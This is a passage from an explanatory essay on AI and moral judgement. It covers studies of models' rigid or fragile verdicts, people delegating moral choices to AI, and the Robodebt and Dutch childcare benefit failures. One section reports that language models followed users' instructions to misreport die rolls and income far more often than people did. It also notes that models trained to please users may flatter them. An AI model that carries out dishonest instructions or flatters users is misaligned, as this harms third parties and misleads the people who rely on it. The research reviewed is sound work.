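Outside the law, models often have no rule to apply. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, to choose which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. They compared the models' choices with those people had made in earlier studies. In the basic experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants.

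When one patient had the better claim in every respect, over 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. They differed on contested cases. People sometimes overlooked a patient's serious crimes if he had children to support, but the models often did not. Some models decided every case by a single attribute. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, while both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of illness or drinking. People mostly put age first too, but some would choose an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

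A model can disagree with most people about a contested case without being wrong. The people in these studies came mainly from rich Western countries, and a majority of them may simply dislike drinkers. But a rule that always decides by age, whatever else is true of the patients, is hard to defend on any moral view, and a hospital that installed a model that follows this rule would have adopted it without discussion.

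The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. Across the fourteen basic choices, 17% of people's answers went against the majority. When each model was asked each question 60 times, between 0.2% and 6% of its answers went against its own usual choice, depending on the model. Dickerson and colleagues regard this as a failure to represent reasonable disagreement. That criticism is fair for a model meant to stand in for public opinion, but less so for one that allocates kidneys, because two patients in identical circumstances should get the same answer.

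Letting a model decline to choose is a better test of whether it detects a hard choice. Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin. People chose it at a fairly steady rate across all the cases, but the models very rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still well below the human rate. The researchers then tried other wordings, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", and the models still seldom chose them.

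A person who flips a coin may think the patients have equal claims, may find neither claim better in the way Chang describes, or may not want to play God. The experiment cannot distinguish between these reasons. Even so, their near absence in the models is worrying. The refusal to ask for more information is the most worrying for a benefit office, where asking for the cleaner's payslip would have made her case easy.

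### How easily a verdict changes

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether models stick to their answer when the same dispute is described differently. They used 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They rewrote each story in eleven ways that kept the central conflict the same, and gave the versions to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

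Small edits to a story, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, no more than changed when the models saw the identical story again. But retelling the story from another point of view, for example in the third person, altered 24%. The models were least stable in cases where blame was hardest to assign. Across the various rewrites, verdicts that blamed nobody changed about half the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed only the other person.

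In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. One could defend this change because his self-assurance might be relevant evidence about him. It would be harder to defend in a benefit office, where a claimant could lose money by sounding too sure of herself.

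How the question was asked mattered even more than how the story was worded. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 23% of verdicts. When the researchers showed the model the story without instructions, the result differed from the original verdict 55% of the time, although another model had to interpret these free-form answers, which adds some error. Without instructions, the models gave no verdict on 21% of the unaltered stories and blamed the narrator in only 9% of cases, compared with 38% when they had to pick a label. Some of the decisiveness that researchers find in models therefore comes from requiring them to pick a label. This can't explain the kidney results, because the models in that experiment had an option for indecision and did not choose it.

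Models that write out long reasoning before answering were not much steadier. Four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19% of their verdicts when the format changed.

The researchers did not test these rewrites on people, so the study does not show that models are less consistent than people. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) does compare models with people, using six simplified Polish criminal cases in which the order of the evidence for and against the defendant was reversed. Participants in the original human experiment, who included judges and prosecutors, considered the defendant guiltier when the incriminating evidence came last. The order also affected GPT-4o's ratings of guilt, and GPT-5.2's to a lesser extent. Telling the models to deliberate carefully or to think like a legal expert did not reliably help.

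A model's size also seems to affect its moral choices. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. After an unpleasant passage, a small Llama model became over 30% less likely to choose the decent action, even in clear cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The far larger GPT-4.1 showed no significant change in most tests.

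A judge should be somewhat sensitive to how a case is presented. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a legal decision-maker has to listen to both sides but should not be won over by the more skilful advocate. A model that never changed its decision would fail to take account of both sides, while one that changes its decision when the same story is told in the third person comes close to rewarding skilful advocacy. People who write well already do better with human officials, and a model could make that advantage larger or smaller. An office can easily test for this by giving the model several versions of the same claim.

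### The quality of the reasons

Moor thought we could judge a machine in grey-area cases by its reasons. *MoReBench* (2025) comes closest to doing that on a large scale. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 marking criteria for its 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might be that the answer mentions a particular person who would be harmed, or explains why one consideration outweighs another. The experts weighted each criterion, and another AI model marked the answers.

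The markers looked at the models' reasoning before the final answer, or a summary of it where the company hides the original. The test covered fourteen models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models met roughly 80% of the criteria for avoiding harmful or illegal advice. They did worst at weighing considerations against each other, which grey-area cases require. They met under half of those criteria on average, with scores ranging from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65% for a large Qwen3 model. A model's skill at mathematics or coding did not predict how well it weighed considerations.

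These low marks do not show that a person would have reasoned better than the models. As a check on the marking, experts were asked to write high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, and those answers scored only 0.53 and 0.55 on average, where 1 is a perfect overall mark. A good short answer by one expert leaves out many things that another expert would put on a list. The marking also favours long-winded models, because they mention more.

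The two sets of expert answers argued for opposite conclusions about the same dilemmas, but their scores in the check did not differ significantly. So it is possible to mark the reasoning in a grey-area case without first agreeing on the answer.

Ordinary readers already think well of the models' advice. Dickerson and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people rated ChatGPT's advice above that of professional advice columnists, and a 2025 study in which a model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. These results are evidence against the view that AI models can't give worthwhile moral advice. But readers were rating how good the advice seemed. A model trained to please its users will tend to score well on that measure, and the same model might have given different advice to a question written in the third person.

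### Training for judgement

If models are too rigid or overconfident, developers can try to train them differently. Dickerson and colleagues did this on a small scale by fine-tuning four open-weight models, which means adjusting finished models with extra examples. They used 40 kidney choices from each of 132 people, training the models on 30 of each person's choices and testing them on the other ten.

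The best of the four, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of people's choices to 77%. When flipping a coin was also an option, it went from 45% to 66%. These are large improvements from fewer than 4,000 examples, though a decision tree, a far simpler program that works through a series of yes-or-no questions, did about as well.

Fine-tuning also led the models to flip a coin in some cases, which none of them had done before, but these were mostly the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped a coin. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models were given only the descriptions of the patients and had no information about who was deciding. But a system that refers cases to an official more or less at random would waste the official's time and still fail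 to refer many of the hard cases.

Tu and colleagues built a system, JusticeAgent, around the model without changing the model itself. Separate AI agents establish each fact that the offence requires. Another agent then decides the case using lessons the system has drawn from earlier cases about how courts respond to particular circumstances. With this help, the share of cases in which Qwen3.8-27B came closest to the court rose from 55% to 85%. When the researchers removed the lessons about circumstances, the errors moved back towards the rigid reading of the statute. This fits Aristotle's view that good judgement comes from experience of particular cases, and it suggests that at least some of the models' formalism can be corrected.

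In the constitution it published for its AI model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, and it keeps only a short list of absolute prohibitions. It accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate but argues, much as Aristotle did, that they can't anticipate every situation.

The constitution states what Anthropic is aiming for, and it is hard to tell from these experiments how far the company has succeeded. Katz and Zamir tested Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Claude Sonnet 5 did well in Tu and colleagues' test, but 15 of its 20 errors were on the rigid side, more than for any of the other three commercial models. With so few cases, that could be chance. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the constitution and one with a rulebook, and test both on cases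 where the law and justice conflict.

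## Experiments on people: what handing over a moral choice does to them

A model that balances law and justice well could still harm the officials who rely on it. In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor warned of moral deskilling, the loss of skill in moral judgement through lack of practice. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, set out her reasoning. Every moral theory takes effort to apply, because someone has to notice which features of a situation matter. People learn to do this through repetition. If software does it for them, their ability may fade, much as people who always follow GPS directions get worse at finding their own way.

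A driver may not mind this, since she can put the effort into something more useful. Vallor thinks that moral skill is different because it is valuable in itself, and that people who could not act justly without a machine would be diminished.

Responsibility shifting means delegating a decision to feel less responsible for it or to escape blame. In 2012 the economists Bartling and Fischbacher showed that some people prefer to delegate a moral decision to another person, and that onlookers then punish them less for a selfish result. Over time, responsibility shifting could also lead to deskilling, because people get less practice at making moral decisions. Experiments have tested whether people shift responsibility to AI, but not whether they lose moral skill as a result.

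### A donation that people could pass on

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave people a choice between two real donations. One was $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough to buy one child a mosquito net. The other was $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to give seven children vitamin A. If participants did nothing for 20 seconds, the malaria donation went ahead. The researchers paid out the chosen donation for about one participant in ten, and the choice did not affect participants' own pay.

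Participants could also delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant. Those who delegated would not learn which charity got the money. The researchers told participants nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated human decisions.

The first study had 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe. The second had over 4,800 from Germany and the United States, chosen to match each country's population by age and gender, and added a version with a hypothetical donation. In all, 5,639 people took part.

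| Study | Delegated when offered an AI | Delegated when offered a person |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 17% | 7% |
| Second study, overall | 28% | 18% |
| Second study, real donation | 30% | 16% |
| Second study, hypothetical donation | 26% | 21% |

Most people in every group kept the decision, but they were clearly more willing to give it to an AI than to another person. This is surprising because outside observers usually object to machines making moral decisions. The result was similar in both countries and did not depend on age or gender. In the first study, it also made no reliable difference whether people were choosing a donation to make or one to destroy.

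People who found the choice hard delegated more often. In the second study, 41% of those who found it very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. Hüholt and Szech did not vary the difficulty, so this is only a correlation. If it holds elsewhere, people will be most tempted to hand over grey-area cases.

### Were they avoiding responsibility?

The hypothetical version tested whether people delegate to escape responsibility. Nobody is responsible for an imaginary donation, so people with that motive should delegate more often when the money is real. With real money, delegation to an AI rose by about four percentage points, while delegation to a person fell by about five. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people feel a duty to decide for themselves if the alternative is another human, whereas an AI seems like a different kind of procedure.

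Another difference between the two versions was that people who declined to delegate in the hypothetical one never had to pick a charity, so they had less effort to avoid. This was true whichever delegate was on offer, so it doesn't explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions.

After the decision, people who had delegated rated their responsibility about three-quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale than people who had not, and the gap was larger with an AI. Delegating may have made people feel less responsible, but people who wanted less responsibility may also have been more likely to delegate. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that they cannot tell which came first.

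Going by the percentages in the first study, 13 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI mentioned wanting to hand over responsibility, as did 12 of the 27 who delegated to a person. The groups offered an AI and a human delegate were the same size, so roughly as many people in each gave this reason. The big difference was that 30 people expected a better decision from the AI, while only one expected one from a human delegate.

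Hüholt and Szech suspect that this confidence in the AI was partly an excuse. They asked everyone in the second study, including those who had kept the decision, how well an AI could make such choices. Ratings were slightly higher when people could use an AI to escape a real decision. People offered an AI rated it 2.81 out of 5 on average when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People offered a human delegate rated AI 2.47 on average in both cases.

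Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, prior opinions of AI are unlikely to explain the difference. But the difference is small, and participants may simply have assumed that a university would not let a bad AI give away real money. That would be a reasonable inference, though they knew almost nothing about the AI.

The experiment shows that people can find it easier to hand a moral choice to a machine than to another person, and it provides some evidence that they do so partly to avoid responsibility. It doesn't show that anyone's judgement got worse. But those who delegated also agreed not to find out what happened, which makes it hard for them to answer for the decision.

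### Vague instructions and dishonest machines

The donation task had no selfish option, but *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when people can make money by delegating. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point reported, so they earned the most by reporting a six every time.

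Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

- When they had to write a rule stating what to report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports.
- When they chose a set of example reports to train the machine, about 50% did.
- When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% did.

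A participant who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has clearly told the machine to lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit has not mentioned lying and can leave the details to the machine. A second study, in which people chose whether to delegate, had almost the same results.

The 15% figure may make people look more dishonest than they were, because moving the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as cheating. The main results still held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead.

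Something similar could happen in a benefit office. A manager might never order staff to stop a cleaner's payments because of late wages. But she could set the software to "maximise savings", and it might use late wages as an easy reason to stop payments. The cleaner would lose the same amount as if the manager had written the rule herself, but the manager would have less reason to feel guilty.

Vague instructions seem to matter more than whether the delegate is a machine. When Köbis and colleagues had participants write instructions in ordinary language, they found no clear evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people to. In a later experiment on declaring income for tax, participants wanted a machine to declare 83% of their income on average, slightly less than the 85% they wanted a person to declare.

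The language models, however, followed instructions to cheat much more often than people did. In the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues report that human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The four language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The most effective remedy was adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's message. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

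An office that replaces its clerks with software loses people who might have refused a bad order, even if the manager keeps all her moral skill. Vallor's argument does not cover this loss.

Delegating does not always make people behave worse. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022), people cooperated more through artificial agents in a game about avoiding a shared loss. Delegating also does not always make others less generous towards the person who delegates. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants were about as generous towards someone who had chosen to let a language model decide as towards someone whose decision the model had taken over at random. People delegated about 41% of their decisions when others could not tell that they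 had done so.

After trying every option, 74% of participants in Köbis and colleagues' language experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues suggest always giving people the option of doing so, or making it the default.

### When the AI is wrong

People can also keep the final decision but adopt an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person is still working on the problem.

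In three experiments at the Wharton School, 1,372 people answered short puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others.

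In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. People with access to it got 71% right when it was set to give correct answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without it, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it about 80% of the time, but many of them would have chosen the same tempting answer without help. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. It means that about one answer in seven was wrong because of the chatbot's advice.

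The chatbot was right about half the time, so people with access to it averaged about 51%, slightly better than people without it. By the same arithmetic, a chatbot that was right only 40% of the time would still have helped a little, if people trusted it just as much. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. But people did not distinguish well between good and bad advice, which makes deferring dangerous.

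Money and feedback helped people reject wrong advice. In the third experiment, participants who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right, rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They still got only 46% right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% on a question they answered without it.

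The experiments used logic puzzles rather than moral choices, so it is harder to draw conclusions from them about a benefit office. An official who weighs mercy against equal treatment gets no immediate feedback on whether she was right. If feedback is what makes people check an AI's advice, they may check it least in grey-area cases. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

### What people ask a chatbot in private

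Laboratory tasks do not show how often people hand over moral judgements in ordinary life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for such cases in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading. A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over value judgements, or hand over personal decisions and actions. The grades for value judgements were roughly these:

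- **None:** the AI helps the user to clarify their own values.
- **Mild:** the user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion but keeps authority over the judgement.
- **Moderate:** the user regularly relies on the AI to judge right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- **Severe:** the user systematically hands over moral judgement, for example by saying that they trust only the AI's ethical guidance.

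According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about one conversation in 2,100 was severe for value judgements. Mild cases occurred in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations for each of the three risks. Sharma and colleagues analysed 7,883 conversations that were moderate or severe for value judgements, which is about one in 190 if they all come from that week's sample.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe level of at least one of the three risks, compared with under 1% of those about software. In the value-judgement cases, users typically asked whether they were in the wrong, or what to think of a partner. The AI often gave a verdict, calling the partner "toxic" or telling the user to leave, and users seldom argued.

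Users also seemed to like such conversations. In a separate set that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to.

However, the grades measure only a risk of influence, not actual influence. People have always asked friends and priests whether they were in the wrong, and the study does not compare Claude with either. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses the word "delegation" only when someone bases a consequential decision on an AI's answer with little checking or thought of their own. A chat transcript seldom shows whether someone relied on the answer in this way.

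Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that people had in fact made judgements contrary to their own values, and found none. In about one conversation in 5,500, they did find people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. But their method could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, and people who have adopted someone else's values may never notice that they have done so.

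The grading is also rough. Over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case could be graded severe and still count as within one level. The rates are good enough to show that extreme dependence is rare and milder reliance is fairly common, though they come from one company's users in a single week. User-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 suggest that the risks have been rising, but the researchers don't know why.

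### Does moral skill fade?

None of these studies measured people's moral skill before and after a long period of relying on AI, and apparently no published study has. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that research on how repeated delegation affects people's ability to deliberate is "almost entirely absent from the literature". Hüholt and Szech describe their results as a snapshot and call for studies that follow people over time.

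The nearest evidence is from medicine, where research on endoscopy cited by Shaw and Nave suggests that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI can become worse at diagnosis without it. Deskilling is therefore a real possibility for expert judgement, but moral judgement may be less vulnerable because people also practise it outside work. Doctors read endoscopy images only at work, whereas an official who no longer rules on late wages still makes moral choices every day at home and among friends.

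But forgiving a brother teaches her little about what a payslip dated 2 March means for someone's rent. Vallor's account suggests that moral skill lies partly in noticing what matters in a particular kind of situation. If so, officials could lose the ability to judge benefit cases while remaining thoughtful in the rest of their lives. That loss would be narrower than the one the critics describe, but still serious for the office.

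A benefit office could test for moral deskilling by randomly assigning new officials to decide cases with or without the software for a year, then giving both groups the same grey-area cases to decide unaided. Experts could write criteria for marking the officials' reasons, as they did for MoReBench. Until somebody runs such a study, moral deskilling remains a reasonable but unproven worry.

### Advice that makes people think

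AI might instead improve people's moral thinking. Landes and colleagues argue that this depends on how the advice works. In their example, Rahij and Sonja are deciding whether to go for a walk when he notices that it is raining. He can tell her, and she can take his word for it, which is deference. Or he can point at the window so that she sees the rain for herself, which they call inspiration.

Sonja's belief depends on Rahij being reliable if she defers, but not once she looks out of the window. Similarly, an AI could tell an official to pay the cleaner, or ask her whether she would make the same exception for a claimant who had never written in. To answer, she has to work out for herself why equal treatment matters, and she can use that understanding in the next case.

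Landes and colleagues therefore favour Socratic advisors, which question users instead of instructing them. Advisors could also point out biases, gather facts people overlook, and suggest ideas nobody has thought of. Landes and colleagues mention a study of professional Go players, whose play improved after they saw how AI programs approached the game.

A model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer. That is a serious fault if the official simply defers to the model. It matters less if she judges the argument herself, because she can learn from a good argument even if it didn't produce the answer. Landes and colleagues note that people can even learn something from a joke.

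Their case is philosophical, and they do not test it on users. They count something as moral enhancement only if it gives people better moral motives, which is a demanding standard. A Socratic advisor might make an official much better at spotting weak arguments without making her care any more about the cleaner. That would not meet their definition, although it would probably still help the cleaner.

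The larger difficulty is that many people may not want to be questioned. Some of the people who gave their donation decision to an AI wanted to be rid of it, and many of Claude's users were asking for a verdict. An official with 24 seconds per case also has no time for a Socratic conversation. An office that wanted the benefits of one would have to give its staff more time, and might have the software withhold its recommendation until the official had written down her own.

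## Deployed systems: welfare debts, health insurance and photo scanning

Governments and companies already use automated systems to help decide who owes money, whose nursing care an insurer will pay for and whom to report to the police. When such a system harms people, the fault may lie in the machine, in the rule its owners gave it, or in the lack of a working appeals process. These faults need very different remedies, even though they look much the same to the person who receives a wrong decision.

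### Robodebt's arithmetic

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme later known as Robodebt. It compared the earnings people had declared while on benefits with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but an employer might report only a total for the year. If someone did not explain a difference between the figures, or only confirmed that the employer's total was correct, the department divided the total evenly across the fortnights, which officials called averaging.

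Suppose a man earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and spends the other half on benefits. He correctly declares no income for those 13 fortnights. His employer reports $13,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and records an income of $500 for every fortnight.

Suppose also that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. The system calculates that he was entitled to only $300 a fortnight while he was out of work. Although he owes nothing, it bills him for the other $200 in each of 13 fortnights, which comes to $2,600, and adds a 10% "recovery fee", for a total of $2,860.

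Averaging can also favour the claimant. Someone who was on the same benefit all year and earned $1,000 every other fortnight should have had their benefit reduced by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. Averaging reduces it by $200 in each of 26 fortnights, or $5,200. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, found that averaging had helped some people and overcharged others. The department told the Ombudsman it had never modelled how many debts were too high or too low.

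The same calculation would have given the right answer for the cleaner whose February and March wages both arrived in March, because she really did earn £900 in each month. Averaging works when earnings are steady. But many people claim benefits precisely because their work has stopped or comes and goes. Glenn investigated complaints from several of them:

| Complainant | Debt demanded | Debt after correction | Circumstances |
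|---|---|---|---|
| Ms H | $5,874.53 | $0 | Left her job in November, but the tax data covered the whole year |
| Mr S | $3,777.43 | $0 | Security guard with irregular shifts |
| Ms G | $2,914.20 | $610.07 | Did not see the letters in an online account she had set up for health insurance |
| Ms D | $2,203.24 | $332.21 | Three casual jobs |
| Ms B | $1,441.64 | $267.51 | Letters went to her parents' address |

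The five demands fell from about $16,200 to about $1,200 in total. People who complain to an ombudsman are not a representative sample, but averaging was not a rare fallback either. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had been through the online system had debts based on it, according to the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. (The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview.)

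### The machine, the rule and the payslips

Robodebt did not use artificial intelligence. The Commission described the automation as "a system of business rules" that could not depart from defined actions, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. But even without these faults, the man in the example would have received a false debt.

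He could also have received it from a person. Glenn describes how staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 cases from July 2015, a year before the online system opened. So the main fault was in the averaging rule. Australian law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, to support people when they had little or nothing coming in. Averaging replaced that income with a figure that might not have been correct for any fortnight.

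The department had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the claimant's agreement. Under the old process, the tax data showed about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of them. An officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details. For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 reviews, some 39 times as many as staff had been investigating each year. It could do this only by leaving out most of the work that officers used to do.

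Claimants now had to find the evidence themselves, for jobs they had left up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. The department still had the legal power to demand records from employers but stopped using it. To push people online, it left the phone number of its compliance staff off the letters. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt.

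The false debts came from a bad rule, and they persisted because the department had removed the easy ways of correcting them. A phone call to the employer would have resolved many of these cases. The cases were not grey areas in Hart's or Chang's sense, since nobody with Mr S's payslips would have thought he owed $3,777.

The people still involved in the process did not always help much. After Ms H sent in bank statements and a contract, a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked for the whole year. The department then wrote to her that she didn't need to do anything further, but eight days later she received a demand from a debt collector.

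### Who knew, and what they did about it

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of welfare policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

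The system began sending 20,000 notices a week in late 2016, and its effects were obvious within about three months. Newspapers ran many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, and there was a report of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister that December to explain what was wrong with averaging. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, also spotted the problem in 2017 and remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

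Glenn's investigation could have stopped the scheme. He criticised the letters, the missing phone number and the burden on claimants, but he was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it decided. Almost any debt would pass that test, because a department that stops collecting information has less evidence that could show a debt is wrong. Ministers then quoted his report for two years as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

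He also objected to critics who spoke of a 20% error rate. That figure was the share of people who owed nothing once they had explained themselves, and it had been about the same under the old manual process. The correction is fair as far as it goes, but the same 20% is 4,000 people out of 20,000 and over 156,000 out of 783,000. The figure also leaves out everyone who never answered the letter, or who could not find their payslips and paid.

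Claimants who could work out what had happened to them could still appeal to a tribunal. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department recalculated those debts but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easy because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In 2018 a law firm reached the same conclusion in draft advice, which the departments neither finalised nor acted on.

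Two claimants took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer declared. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone that November.

Officials and ministers could end averaging whenever they liked, and they eventually did so with an announcement. This history therefore fits poorly with the idea that people who delegate to a machine lose authority over it. The Commission blamed dishonesty, haste and a political wish for savings, and it called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Automation added scale by letting the government make demands on hundreds of thousands of people without employing enough staff to hear their answers.

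### Robodebt in 2026

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another $1.75 billion in debts. It also settled a class action, which paid out about $112 million in 2022. The claimants' lawyers later appealed that settlement, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new one that adds $475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

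Holding individuals to account has taken nearly as long. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who approved the scheme's development as social services minister and later became prime minister. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

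The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit such systems. The framework would include a clear route to review, plain explanations, and rules and algorithms that outside experts could inspect. Australia still has no such law. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026), but the government was unlikely to support it, according to an article reproduced in her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

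Besides Robodebt, officials used a less well-known unlawful method of calculating debts for decades. When they reviewed a claim and a person's pay period did not line up with the benefit fortnight, they spread the pay across two or more fortnights. Klapdor's *Miscalculation* describes a hypothetical claimant who correctly received $526.50 over four weeks. Using this method, officials would have charged the claimant with an overpayment of $62.70. The practice goes back to at least 1991 and may affect 5.3 million debts held by 2.9 million people. Officials have been unable to work out when or why it began. It probably also affected some of the Robodebt claimants whose debts staff recalculated from payslips.

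The public noticed Robodebt as soon as it was running at full speed, and it lasted about four years. Hardly anyone noticed the older practice in its roughly thirty years, perhaps because the sums were small and arrived a few at a time. So an automated error does more damage per year but may be easier to detect.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare. From 2005, the tax authority paid parents this allowance in advance, based on their own estimates, and later checked whether they had used the hours and paid their own share. If they could not prove it, the authority often demanded the whole year's allowance back.

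Suppose childcare costs a family €12,000 and the state pays €10,000 of it. The parents must pay the other €2,000, but they can find bank statements for only €1,900. Under this all-or-nothing approach, they must repay the full €10,000 because they cannot document the last €100. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by constitutional experts at the Council of Europe, describes families who had received €30,000 a year and had to repay several years' worth in full.

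The tax authority also used a risk model, a program trained on past correct and incorrect applications, to select suspicious applications for closer checks. Citizenship was one of its many indicators. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that using citizenship in this way was discriminatory and broke European data protection law.

The model and the repayment rule caused different kinds of harm. The model affected which parents had to produce bank statements, and the rule determined what happened to those who could not find them all. Choosing families at random would have avoided singling out people of foreign origin, but the authority would still have ruined families over small errors. If it had kept the model and recovered only the unproven amount, the discrimination would have continued, but the family in the example would have owed €100.

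Staff also treated parents harshly without software. After an outcry in 2013 over a fraud ring that brought people into the country to claim allowances and then leave, the authority set up a special team. The team investigated whole groups of parents on the assumption that 80% of them were "bad" and 20% "good". In its best-known case, it stopped the allowances of one childminding agency's clients and eventually found no fraud. Between 2012 and 2019, officials also labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which prevented them from repaying in instalments. A later check found the label unjustified in 94% of cases.

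### An office that had to work like a machine

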